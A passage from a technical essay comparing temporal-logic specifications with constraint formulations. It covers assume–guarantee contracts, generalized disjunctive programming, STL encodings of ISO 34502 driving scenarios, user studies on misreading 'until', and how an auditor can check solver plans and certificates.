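Some constraint sets probably have no compact negation. One example is the earlier requirement that two machines can share a list of jobs equally. Its negation is that no split is equal, and 20 jobs have about a million splits. If every template had a negation of similar size, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. LTL avoids this problem because it has no hidden variables, so every part of a formula is either true or false at each step. The lack of hidden variables is also one reason LTL cannot express the job requirement.

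### What a system inherits from its components

An assume–guarantee contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. The component must satisfy G whenever its environment satisfies A, and otherwise it may do anything. A behaviour therefore meets the contract if it satisfies "if A then G", or equivalently "not A, or G".

Suppose a component assumes that its input i is at most 2 and guarantees that its output o is at most i. Both conditions are linear, but the contract as a whole describes a non-convex set, so a conjunction of linear constraints cannot express it. The pair i = 0, o = 0 satisfies the contract, and so does i = 4, o = 10, because an input of 4 breaks the assumption. Their midpoint, i = 2, o = 5, violates it. Temporal logic can express the contract directly as "not A, or G", where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee.

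Contracts on the parts of a system do not always give a guarantee for the whole. Suppose two machines share a power line, and each has the contract "if the other draws at most 1, I draw at most 1". If both draw 5, each has met its contract because the other broke the assumption.

The exact conditions for avoiding this come from Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*. In their setting, each agent in a physical network has its own STL formula. The engineer divides the agents into groups, and each group may make assumptions about neighbouring agents outside it. The contracts guarantee all the formulas if and only if

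- every agent that satisfies its own formula also satisfies what neighbouring groups assume about it, and
- the groups do not form a loop in which each makes an assumption that the previous one is able to break.

To see why this is enough, suppose every group meets its contract but a member of some group D breaks group C's assumption. By the condition on formulas, that member must have violated its own formula. D still met its contract, so D's assumption must have been broken too. Repeating this argument eventually leads back to a group already visited, which forms a loop. The proof treats contracts as sets of behaviours, so it also holds for requirements written as constraints.

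Kanno and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ring of 12 agents, each with two water tanks and a pump that also feeds the next agent's upper tank. The formulas required each upper tank to stay within a band for 300 seconds. Within 200 seconds, each lower tank also had to reach a minimum level and then hold it for 100 seconds. Larger groups have less outside influence to guard against but bigger problems to solve:

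| Division of the 12 agents | Smallest margin | Longest solving time (s) | Most binaries in one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 groups of one | −2.18 | 0.34 | 127 |
| 3 groups of four | −1.76 | 5.28 | 508 |
| 4 groups fitted to the formulas | 0.82 | 5.44 | 508 |
| 2 groups of six | 1.24 | 27.28 | 762 |
| 1 group of twelve | 2.83 | 161.89 | 1,524 |

A negative margin means that at least one group could not guarantee its formulas. The fitted division exposes only agents with looser formulas to outside pumps, and planning with it was 30 times faster than planning for all twelve agents together. Agent 1 assumed that agent 12 would keep its pump voltage between −1 and 1, although the pump allows −1.5 to 1.5, and this was the only assumption a neighbour could break. It amounts to two linear inequalities per step, so the experiment needed temporal logic for the guarantees but not for the assumptions.

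Another way to break a loop is to use the order of steps in time, which a negated "until" can express. Suppose ok_1 means "machine 1 draws at most 1" and ok_2 means the same for machine 2. Machine 1's contract is ¬(ok_2 U ¬ok_1), meaning that it never exceeds the limit at a step if machine 2 has kept to it at every earlier step. Machine 2's contract is the same with the machines swapped. If either machine ever exceeded the limit, a machine that did so at the first such step would have broken its contract, so both stay within the limit forever. The argument needs the looser definition of "until", which allows ok_2 to fail at the same step as ok_1. Under the stricter definition, both machines could exceed the limit at the same step without breaking either contract.

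*Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) uses a similar argument in continuous time. It defines a stronger way of satisfying a contract, then extends the guarantee from one short interval to the next. Controllers must meet this stronger condition, and Kanno and colleagues know of systematic ways to build such controllers only for restricted classes of STL formulas.

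### Contracts made of plain inequalities

The general rule for combining two contracts, (A, G) and (A', G'), is full of negations. The combined assumption is

(A ∧ A') ∨ (A ∧ ¬G) ∨ (A' ∧ ¬G'),

and the combined guarantee is (G ∨ ¬A) ∧ (G' ∨ ¬A'). Nevertheless, Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, present a tool that computes with contracts and accepts only lists of linear inequalities. Assumptions may refer only to a component's inputs, and guarantees only to its inputs and outputs. Instead of the exact combination, Pacti computes a slightly weaker contract that fits this form.

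In one Pacti example, two buffers are connected in series. The first has input i and output o, assumes i ≤ 2 and guarantees o ≤ i. The second has input o and output o', assumes o ≤ 1 and guarantees o' ≤ o. Pacti looks for a condition on i alone that ensures o ≤ 1. Since o ≤ i, the condition i ≤ 1 is enough, and it also implies i ≤ 2. Combining o' ≤ o with o ≤ i eliminates o and gives o' ≤ i. The system's contract is therefore "if i ≤ 1, then o' ≤ i".

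Here the simplification loses nothing for a user who sees only i and o'. At i = 1.5, the first buffer may output 1.5, and for that input the second guarantees nothing. In other cases, a list of linear inequalities is not expressive enough. Suppose the first buffer has no assumption and guarantees both o ≤ i and o ≤ 3 − i. These guarantees ensure o ≤ 1 when i ≤ 1 or i ≥ 2, but not in between, since i = 1.5 allows o = 1.5. The weakest assumption that works is "i ≤ 1 or i ≥ 2", and a list of linear inequalities can cover only one of these two ranges.

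One contract refines another if any component that meets it can safely replace a component built to the other. The definition involves complements, but Incer and colleagues prove that refinement can be checked without them. The new contract must accept every input that the old one accepts, and on those inputs its guarantee must imply the old guarantee. Suppose the old contract is "if i ≤ 0.5, then o' ≤ 1", and an engineer wants to use the two buffers instead. The buffers' contract assumes i ≤ 1, which follows from i ≤ 0.5. When i ≤ 0.5, it allows o' to be at most 0.5, so the replacement is safe. Linear programs can check both conditions. No complements are needed because the contract keeps A and G as separate lists instead of merging them into "if A then G".

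Pacti can also derive the contract of a missing component. Suppose a system must guarantee o' ≤ 2i + 1 whenever i ≤ 1, and the engineer already has a component that guarantees o ≤ 2i whenever i ≤ 2. The missing component then needs the contract "if o ≤ 2, then o' ≤ o + 1".

Incer and colleagues apply this to a self-driving car that approaches a crosswalk. Each of the car's controllers has an LTL requirement, and a probabilistic model checker calculates how likely the controller is to meet it, given how reliably the car recognises objects. They approximate these results with linear lower bounds. For pedestrians, the system must meet its requirement with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk, between 1 and 10. They then use Pacti to derive that the car must recognise a pedestrian with probability at least 1.02 − 0.063d, and never below 0.6, which is about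 96% at distance 1 and 70% at distance 5. They use temporal logic to specify what each controller must do and linear inequalities to pass the resulting probability bounds between components.

The restriction to lists becomes a problem when a requirement contains an "or". In another example, five robots move on a grid, and no two may occupy the same cell. For each pair, the differences in their coordinates must satisfy |Δx| + |Δy| ≥ 1, which is an "or" of four linear inequalities. Pacti cannot express this as one contract, so the team splits it into four cases. The five robots form ten pairs, so there are 4^10, or about a million, ways to choose one case per pair at each step.

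Pacti also refuses to combine two components if each drives an input that the other makes assumptions about. This prevents the loops described by Kanno and colleagues, but it also excludes feedback systems whose contracts could be justified by an argument over time. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) applies Pacti to spacecraft and aircraft but still uses only linear inequalities, although it notes that the tool's design would allow other languages. Testing remains an open problem for all of these languages. According to *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023), nobody yet knows a sound way to extend the theory of testing from ordinary properties to contracts.

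### Logic without temporal operators

Operations researchers can combine constraints in a language called generalized disjunctive programming (GDP). A GDP model puts constraints into blocks, each with a true/false variable, and arranges the blocks in groups. The solver must choose exactly one block from each group, and logical statements relate the choices, as in "if block 1 is on, then block 4 is off". Software translates the model into mixed-integer constraints, using either big-M terms or the tighter hull reformulation. Users can switch between the two without rewriting the model, so this advantage is not unique to temporal logic.

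A heating example by Bhattacharya, Ma and Vrabie (2020), in *Model Predictive Control of Discrete-Continuous Energy Systems via Generalized Disjunctive Programming*, shows how GDP handles time. A thermostat with setpoint r switches off when the temperature T reaches r + γ and on when it falls to r − γ. The model has one block for each combination of the heater's present and next state:

| Now | Next | Condition on the temperature |
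|---|---|---|
| on | on | T < r + γ |
| on | off | T ≥ r + γ |
| off | on | T ≤ r − γ |
| off | off | T > r − γ |

In GDP, the temporal operator "next" is written as an index, t + 1, and longer requirements also use indices. To keep the heater off for ten steps after it switches off, the modeller adds one logical statement: if the "on, then off" block applies at step t, the heater is off at steps t + 1 to t + 10. GDP has no built-in "until", so the modeller has to write out its steps each time.

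*Extensions to Generalized Disjunctive Programming* (Perez and Grossmann, 2023) adds nesting, so that a block can contain its own group of blocks. For instance, a company might choose whether to build a plant and, if so, which process to use there. Modellers previously had to flatten such hierarchies and add a dummy block with no constraints for when the outer choice is "no". Perez and Grossmann prove that the hull relaxation of the nested form is at least as tight as that of the flattened one.

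Perez and Grossmann also found a gap in the rule that modellers traditionally used to link the levels, which was "the outer block is on if and only if exactly one inner block is on", written with an exclusive "or". When two inner blocks are on, the exclusive "or" is false, so the rule allows this while the outer block is off. They replace it with a counting predicate, which requires exactly one inner block to be on if the outer block is on, and none if it is off.

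In GDP, as in Kurtz and Lin's 2022 encoding, switching off a block does not negate it, because its constraints may still hold. In *Event Constrained Programming*, Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues (2025) fix this as in the "until" example, by pairing each condition h ≤ 0 with a second block that requires h > 0. The variable is then true exactly when the condition holds, apart from the usual small tolerance for the strict inequality. They note that omitting the second block rarely causes trouble in practice because the objective usually pushes the variables to their correct values.

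The objective can also favor solutions that break a rule while satisfying its encoding. Suppose y_i = 1 implies that valve i is closed, and a rule allows at most two of three valves to be closed. If closing valves saves money, the solver can close all three and set y_1 = y_2 = 1 and y_3 = 0. The rule appears to hold because y_3 = 0 still allows valve 3 to be closed. With the second block, y_3 = 0 would force that valve open.

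Ovalle and colleagues use these variables for event constraints, which require a logical combination of conditions to hold with at least a given probability, or for at least a given fraction of time or space. In one case study, they choose capacities for an electrical network with 5 generators and 20 lines under 1,000 random demand scenarios. The model can require a minimum number of generators and lines, rather than all of them, to stay within their safety limits at once, which allows cheaper designs. The standard translation has 68,000 binary variables.

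Event constraints alone cannot require events to happen in a particular order. If all moments count equally and each condition concerns the state at one moment, rearranging the moments of a run does not change the fraction of time for which the event holds. A robot that registers before entering a zone therefore scores the same as one that enters first. To impose the order, the modeller needs constraints that link different time steps, such as those that implement "until".

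### Twenty-four driving scenarios from one template

The best test of reuse is a specification that somebody actually had to write. ISO 34502 is an international standard for evaluating the safety of automated driving. Among other things, it lists 24 situations in which traffic on a motorway can endanger a car. They combine three kinds of road section, two behaviours of the car itself (keeping or changing lane) and four behaviours of another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating and braking). Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, wrote all 24 in STL using one template. Each scenario is a conjunction of

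- a period without danger at the start,
- the road section, and
- the disturbance, which consists of initial conditions, the car's behaviour and the other vehicle's behaviour.

Only eight of the 24 scenarios needed a new disturbance. The other 16 reuse these eight and change the road section. All 24 share one definition of danger, based on a published rule for safe distances. A following car is too close if braking comfortably would not prevent a crash when the vehicle in front brakes as hard as possible.

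The template made corrections easy, because changing a definition automatically updated every scenario that used it. The team tested seven of the formulas on drone recordings of German motorways, using 32,398 recorded encounters in which danger arises after a safe period. At first, 74.2% of the encounters matched at least one formula. The definitions of "accelerating" and "braking" had considered only the difference in speed between the vehicles. Changing them to include a vehicle's own acceleration raised the share to 93.5%, and relaxing the definition of "ahead of" raised it to 96.1%. These percentages measure coverage of the team's own definition of danger and do not show that the formulas agree with human experts.

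Negation helped with these revisions. Some members of the team had built STL Debugger, a tool that generates example signals for any formula. To see what a revision had changed, they asked it for a signal that satisfied "old version and not new version". With handwritten one-way constraints, the same request would have run into the hidden-binaries problem.

Reuse also had limits. The team's first versions lacked the initial safe period, so most of the formulas were trivially true on some recordings. For example, "keeps its lane until danger" holds immediately if danger is present from the start. In scenario 2, a vehicle leaves the lane and reveals a slower one ahead of it. The team could not use its existing cut-out formula there because that formula places the danger between the car and the vehicle that leaves. Some names are also misleading. For instance, fasterThan(a, b) is true when b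 is faster than a. The published formulas use it consistently, but an engineer who relied on the name when reusing it would probably get the comparison backwards.

Joining temporal formulas with "and" creates a subtler problem, because the formulas can be satisfied by different events. In the scenario where another vehicle cuts in, one formula requires the car to keep its lane until danger occurs, and another requires that the vehicle eventually cuts in dangerously. The car could keep its lane until a first dangerous moment, leave the lane and come back, and only then meet a vehicle that cuts in. Both formulas would be true, although the car did not keep its lane up to the cut-in. STL can express the intended requirement, but only by merging both formulas into a single "until", which makes them harder to reuse separately.

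The lane causes a similar difficulty. STL cannot store a value for later use, so a formula cannot refer to "the lane in which the car started". Reimann and colleagues therefore supply the lane as an input to each formula, and suggest using an extension of STL that can store values. On a road with three lanes, joining three copies of the formula with "or", one for each lane, would also work.

Constraint sets handle both cases easily because they can include hidden variables, which also make them hard to negate. A modeller can add one binary variable for each time step to mark the dangerous moment and one for each lane to mark where the car started, then use the same binaries in every part of the requirement.

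## Can people read the formulas?

Temporal logic uses everyday words such as "always" and "until", and many papers that use it claim that people can interpret its formulas. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 38 papers that mention temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency", and 25 of them claimed that people can interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social-science research in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

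In some experiments, participants had to decide whether one trajectory satisfies a formula, translate between formulas and English, or judge whether every trajectory that satisfies a formula is acceptable. Siu and colleagues tested the last task directly because anyone who approves a safety specification has to make that judgement.

### Does every permitted plan win?

The participants were 62 adults, some recruited from a pool of volunteers from the general public and others by writing to formal-methods research groups. The cases came from a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team must reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Each case showed a starting position and an STL specification for blue's plans, with 17 to 49 symbols. The participant chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, some plan that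 satisfies it loses, or no plan can satisfy it. Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, and earned money for each correct answer.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%, but always answering "valid" would give about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants leaned towards answering "valid". They were right more often than not about valid specifications, and wrong more often than not about specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. This is the dangerous kind of error in a safety review, because the reviewer approves a specification that permits harm.

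How the specifications were presented made no significant difference to how well participants did. Some cases showed the raw formula, some replaced the symbols with English words and put each condition on its own indented line, and some used a decision tree. Participants said they preferred the English version but did not do significantly better with it, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Longer or more deeply nested specifications tended to be slightly harder, but the difference was not significant.

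People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants most familiar with the field were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The task tests more than reading. A participant may understand every symbol and still overlook a losing plan, because there are many possible plans and the game has its own rules. A list of constraints would pose the same difficulty. The experiment shows that people often cannot validate a specification by looking at a formula, but not that the notation is the cause.

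### Working through examples

In education research, students usually learn more from exercises than from passive study. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether this also holds when people learn to check specifications. In their game, a blue agent must reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one cell of a red player. Each of 55 participants judged ten specifications as either "valid" or "invalid".

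One group only saw the formulas. The other two had to draw trajectories that satisfied the specification before they answered. They needed three winning trajectories to answer "valid" and one losing trajectory to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any trajectory that violated the formula.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| formula only | 62% ± 13% | 20 |
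| own trajectories, unchecked | 66% ± 16% | 36 |
| own trajectories, checked by software | 67% ± 16% | 40 |

The overall average was 65% ± 15%, and the groups did not differ significantly. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, which left only 13 to 15 in each group. With these averages and group sizes, the true effect of drawing checked trajectories could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16. The scoring also slightly disadvantaged the checked group. Its members could give up on a question after three rejected trajectories. This happened on 8 of 160 questions, which were marked wrong whatever the participant then guessed.

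In the unchecked group, 34% of the trajectories participants drew violated the specification they were meant to satisfy. Some missed a time bound by one step, while others ignored whole parts of the formula. But when a specification was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn trajectories that satisfied it than those who answered correctly. This would be expected if they drew three legal, winning trajectories and concluded that all the others win too.

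One participant reported a better strategy of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the robot could not get caught, the participant then asked whether it could miss the target. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help people think this way by showing them trajectories that satisfy the formula with the smallest possible margin.

The rise from 45% to 65% does not show progress, because the two averages are not comparable. Guessing would score 33% in the first study, which offered three answers, and 50% in the second, which offered two. The second study's formulas were also longer, with 43 to 97 symbols, and its average leaves out the people who gave up. The usual correction for guessing turns the scores into 18% and 30%, but it assumes that people who do not know the answer guess evenly among the options. Participants in the first study favoured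 "valid". In the second study, whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy, so it is unclear how general that bias is.

### Misreading "until"

Much smaller formulas also cause trouble. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked people about LTL formulas that describe a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. In the first round, 90 students wrote questions for each other. The questions that exposed the most mistakes then went to 57 other students, 29 researchers who knew LTL and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, covered LTL on finite runs as well as beginners. The table gives the share of wrong answers, with the 2022 study in the first three rows:

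| Participants | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 22 students on a course using finite-run LTL (2023) | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course (2024) | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people from a symposium on finite-run logics | 20% | 34% |
| 31 embedded-systems students, textbook only | 48% | 66% |
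| 24 embedded-systems students, after a lecture | 39% | 63% |

The questions differed between groups, so only large differences in the results mean much. The researchers had chosen many of the questions because people got them wrong, so the percentages probably overstate how often people misread ordinary formulas of this size, though real specifications are much longer. In every group, writing formulas was harder than reading them.

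People typically misread "until" in two ways. In LTL, "A until B" requires B to happen. Many people read it as "A holds as long as B has not happened", which is the meaning of a separate operator called "weak until", so they accept a run in which A holds forever and B never happens. In the 2022 study, half of the 57 students, nine of the 11 who thought aloud and two of the researchers made this mistake. Others believed that A has to stop when B happens.

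One test question, "(Red until Blue) and always Red", can expose both mistakes. It means the red light is always on and the blue light is on at some point. People who forget that Blue must happen will translate it as "red is always on". People who think Red must stop will find the formula contradictory. In their 2026 talk *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues were still asking their audience whether A has to stop in "A until B".

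Specialists also make mistakes with these operators. The 2022 study began after two of its researchers heard a roboticist introduce LTL with an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The study itself contains a slip about "until". Greenman and colleagues call G(Red) U (¬Red), which some students wrote, unsatisfiable. But an "until" is satisfied if its right-hand side holds at the first step, so every run that starts with the red light off satisfies the formula.

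The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". The formula "if Red, then Green" applies only to the first step and needs an "always" in front to mean "whenever Red, then Green". Four students made another error, which the driving scenarios allowed. They described "red is on exactly once" with two formulas joined by "and", but a different red step could satisfy each formula.

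Finite runs add misreadings of their own. Take the rule "whenever red is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after", written as

G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)).

On an infinite run this rule makes the light blink. A finite run cannot satisfy the rule if the light ever comes on, because every step with red on requires red to be on again two steps later. Seven answers in the follow-up missed this, including one from the symposium. The mistake matters whenever someone applies a specification written for infinite runs to a fixed horizon.

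### Training

Advocates of temporal logic can reply that its users are trained specialists, not volunteers from the general public, and there is some evidence that trained people do better. Students on the course that used finite-run LTL answered 92% of the original 2022 test correctly after one lecture on LTL. But symposium attendees, who included leading researchers in the field, got a third of their formulas wrong. They were given only 15 minutes at first, and some may have rushed. Siu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with Z, another formal specification language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training.

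Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, turned the list of misreadings into a free online tutor. It starts from a random correct formula and changes it to match known mistakes, for example by deleting an "always". The altered formulas become the wrong answers in a multiple-choice question, so each wrong choice points to a particular misconception, and the tutor then sets more questions about it. By April 2025 about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. The most common errors, 29% of the total, involved an unstated "always". Prasad and colleagues do not report whether users improve, so the results are evidence only about which mistakes people make.

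### Requirement patterns

Most requirements engineers write fall into a few types. Requirement patterns give each type a name and a fixed translation into logic. Examples are "a never occurs", "a precedes b" and "a leads to b". A scope can limit where the pattern applies, as in "between s and t". The engineer chooses a pattern and fills in the events without writing any temporal operators.

The best evidence for patterns comes from *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019), in which 215 computer-science students formalised rules of the kind that companies and hospitals must follow. Students who used patterns produced more correct specifications than those who used LTL or a query language for streams of events, although among the 66 master's students, those using the query language did as well as those using patterns. Earlier experiments,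 reported in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020), tested how well people understand existing specifications in the same three languages, and people understood the patterns best.

The 2019 paper also contains an error that shows why patterns help. It gives ¬activity_2 U activity_1 as a correct formalisation of "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened". This is the misreading of "until" described above. If neither activity ever happens, the rule is satisfied, but the formula is false because it requires activity 1 to happen. The correct formula needs the weak "until". An engineer who chooses the pattern "activity 1 precedes activity 2" does not have to choose between the two kinds of "until", because the person who wrote the pattern's translation has already done so. If Czepa and colleagues also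 graded answers by the stronger formula, students who wrote the correct one lost marks, which would make LTL look slightly worse than it is.

Patterns work only for requirements that fit one of them. The robot's formula, in which a second deadline starts when the robot reaches the charger, would need an extended pattern with time limits.

### Structured English and explanations

The evidence is weak for the most obvious remedy, replacing symbols with English words. Researchers have found no gain in accuracy, and they have found that English words cause misreadings of their own. The modelling language Electrum writes "next" as "after", so some students put it between two conditions, as in English. The resulting formulas were valid in Electrum but had a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" for later students, and their data suggest that this helped.

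English can also be ambiguous where a formula is not. "Blue will turn on" may mean that the blue light is on now or later, or that it is off now and comes on later. Automatic translations of formulas into English can be hard to read too. The tutor turns F(n → G z) into "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which Prasad and colleagues admit is confusing.

Written explanations might help readers more than word-for-word translations. In *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), 25 practitioners read software requirements derived from regulations, first without and then with plain-language explanations. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.29 to 4.17, and the rate at which they identified concerns rose from 40% to 59%. But the requirements were not temporal-logic formulas, and self-ratings can be a poor measure of understanding, as the overconfident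 experts in the capture-the-flag study showed. The increase in concerns is more promising because it suggests that people were looking for faults instead of reasons to approve.

People may also fail to state what they want in any language. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) found that specifications inferred from how people arranged objects captured their wishes better than those the same people stated directly. Both natural language and the formal language had shortcomings. If this result carries over to behaviour over time, a better notation would solve only part of the problem.

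### Tools that show what a formula allows

Debugging tools let engineers test a formula instead of relying on their reading of it. If an engineer has misread "until", the STL Debugger that Reimann and colleagues used may reveal the mistake by producing an unexpected run. The LTL tutor's stepper shows which parts of a formula hold at each step of a run. Neither paper measures how many errors its tool prevents. Examples may not be enough, since Hurley and colleagues found that the ones people drew themselves did not significantly improve their verdicts. Tools may do better if they search for examples that people would not think of.

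Such aids matter more now that language models can write formulas for people who do not know the logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that these users cannot easily tell whether a formula matches the requirement. It proposes short explanations that link each part of the requirement to part of the formula, together with timeline pictures.

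An interface can also hide the formula altogether. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic asked about an AI agent's behaviour using ASQ-IT, a system that expresses their queries in finite-run LTL. They could choose relevant queries and understand the output, although some had trouble with the syntax for constraints. This suggests that people find temporal operators natural enough to use when the software handles the notation. It is weaker evidence that people can read the formulas, because the participants asked questions about an agent and did not have to judge whether a specification was safe.

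Tools cannot catch every misreading. Greenman and colleagues point out that if an engineer builds the same mistake into both the system and the formula, the system satisfies the formula and the tool reports no error.

### The missing comparison with constraints

None of these studies gives readers the same requirement both as a formula and as constraints, so poor results for formulas do not count in favour of constraints. The typical errors suggest that neither notation would win every time. Several of them concern counting, which constraints handle in one line. Let r_t and b_t be 1 if the red or blue light is on at step t:

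| Requirement | Wrong formula that people wrote | What is wrong with it | Correct formula | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red is on exactly once | F(r ∧ X G ¬r) | red may also be on earlier | ¬r U (r ∧ ¬X F r) | r_0 + ... + r_N = 1 |
| red is never on three steps in a row | G ¬X X X r | bans red from the fourth step on | G ¬(r ∧ X r ∧ X X r) | r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} ≤ 2, for t in 0..N−2 |
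| blue is on at least twice | F b U F b | once is enough | F(b ∧ X F b) | b_0 + ... + b_N ≥ 2 |

Fourteen people made the first mistake in the follow-up study alone. The second mistake appeared in 11 answers from the embedded-systems class, which took two tests, so some students may have made it twice. The third came from the symposium. A template also states which steps each constraint applies to, as in "for t in 0..N", so an omitted "always" would be easier to see.

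For "until", either the template or the formula could be easier to read. Readers of the formula (x ≤ 2) U (x ≤ 0) often forget the requirement to reach the charger. They might notice it in the template, where it has its own line, u_N ≤ c_N. But the template also has an auxiliary variable, u_t, that the formula doesn't, and readers must first work out what it means. A second, nested deadline adds more such variables to the template, so the formula may well be easier to follow.

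An experiment could test which notation people understand better by giving one group temporal-logic formulas and another group constraint templates for the same requirements. Participants should include people trained in temporal logic, people trained in optimisation and people with neither background, since each notation will look clearer to those who already use it. The tutorials should be equally long, and some requirements should suit each notation, such as nested deadlines for the logic and budgets for the constraints. A third group, given the requirements in careful English, would show whether either notation is better than English.

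Participants would first judge whether each of several trajectories satisfies the requirement, which half of them violate. This would test reading separately from the harder task of considering every trajectory. Participants would then look for planted errors, with the same error in both notations. For example, the formula could use the weak "until" where the template omits u_N ≤ c_N. The experimenters should report accuracy separately for correct and faulty specifications, because a reader who approves everything can still score 50%.

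The groups would have to be larger than those in the study by Hurley and colleagues. If scores again have a standard deviation of 15 points, the experiment needs about 36 people per notation to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Testing each of the three backgrounds separately would take that many people per notation in each background, or 216 for formulas and templates alone.

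## What an auditor would have to trust

Several steps separate what somebody wants from a guarantee that others can rely on. Somebody writes a requirement in English, and a person or a language model turns it into a formula. An encoder turns the formula into constraints, a solver returns a plan, and a world model predicts what the plan will do. The trusted base contains every step that nobody can check independently.

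| Step | What can go wrong | How to detect it | Does a formula help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| requirement to formula | the formula has a different meaning | example runs, comparison of several translations | yes, because software can generate the runs and compare the formulas |
| formula to constraints | a wrong M, a time window off by one | check the plan against the formula, or prove the encoder correct | yes, it gives the checker something to compare with |
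| constraints to solver's answer | rounding errors, bugs | check the plan, or a certificate if there is no plan | for plans only |
| plan to predicted states | the states do not follow from the control inputs | recompute them from the world model | no |
| world model to reality | the system behaves differently | compare observations with predictions | very little |

### Checking a plan

A small program can check a plan against a formula without a solver, by evaluating the formula from the inside out. For a formula with m parts and a plan with N + 1 steps, this takes at most about m(N + 1)² look-ups. With 50 parts and 1,000 steps, that is about 50 million look-ups, which take a computer roughly a second. Finding the plan can take exponential time.

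Given a correct encoding of the robot's formula, (x ≤ 2) U[0,2] ((x ≤ 0) ∧ F[1,3](x ≥ 4)), a solver might return the plan 2, 1, 0, 1, 3, 4. If the encoder's time window is off by one, so that the goal may come up to 4 steps after the charger instead of 3, the solver might return 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

The plan 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 comes from a badly chosen M. The modeller writes x_s ≤ M(1 − λ_s), where λ_s is 1 if the solver selects step s for the charger visit. M = 10 would be enough, but the modeller chooses 1,000,000 to be safe. The constraint is still correct in exact arithmetic, but solvers work with rounded numbers. By default, Gurobi accepts a value for a binary variable if it is within 0.00001 of a whole number, according to *A Compact Weight-Space Integer Programming Formulation for Balanced Minimum Evolution* (2026). It can therefore choose λ_2 = 0.999998 and λ_1 = 0.000002. The constraint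 for step 2 becomes x_2 ≤ 2, so the solver counts a charger visit even though the robot never went below x = 2.

The checker evaluates the formula on each plan without looking at the constraints:

| | 2, 1, 0, 1, 3, 4 | 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot at the charger by step 2 | step 2 | step 1 | never |
| steps (0 to 2) from which the goal comes within 1 to 3 steps | step 2 | step 2 | step 2 |
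| both at the same step | step 2 | never | never |
| x ≤ 2 up to that step | yes | – | – |
| verdict | satisfies | violates | violates |

For this plan, the auditor no longer needs to trust the encoder or the solver, but the checker needs exact arithmetic. Gurobi lets a plan break a constraint by up to 0.000001, so it may return x_5 = 3.9999995, which violates the formula. The planner can avoid this by requiring a margin, such as 0.001. The checker should also recompute the states from the plan's control inputs, because the solver's list of states may not follow the robot's dynamics.

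A modeller who writes constraints directly can also check a plan by substituting it into them. With λ_2 rounded to 1, this check catches the oversized M, because x_2 = 2 violates x_2 ≤ 0. It does not catch the wrong time window, because the constraints themselves contain that error. To catch it, the modeller needs a second, independent statement of the requirement, which could be a few lines of ordinary code. Temporal-logic formulas have the advantage that one evaluator works for all of them, so engineers need to test the evaluator only once.

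### When the solver finds nothing

Checking a plan cannot reveal valid plans that the encoding wrongly excludes. Suppose the robot can move at most 2 units per step and the modeller uses 1 instead of 14 in the goal constraint x_{s+d} ≥ 4 − 14(2 − λ_s − μ_d). The constraint then requires x ≥ 2 or x ≥ 3 even at steps that the solver has not selected for the goal, which conflicts with the charger visit or the speed limit. The solver correctly reports that the constraints have no solution, although the plan 2, 1, 0, 1, 3, 4 satisfies the formula.

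A safety proof succeeds when the solver finds no run that violates the specification. That result is harder to check than a violating run would be. Szeider (2026) describes the same asymmetry for optimal plans in *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers*. Anyone can check a solution by substituting it into the constraints, but showing that no better one exists takes a proof.

Solvers can write such proofs in a format called VIPR. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced it and kept it simple, so that people who know nothing about solution algorithms can write their own checkers. A VIPR certificate lists statements, each of which follows from earlier ones by one of four rules:

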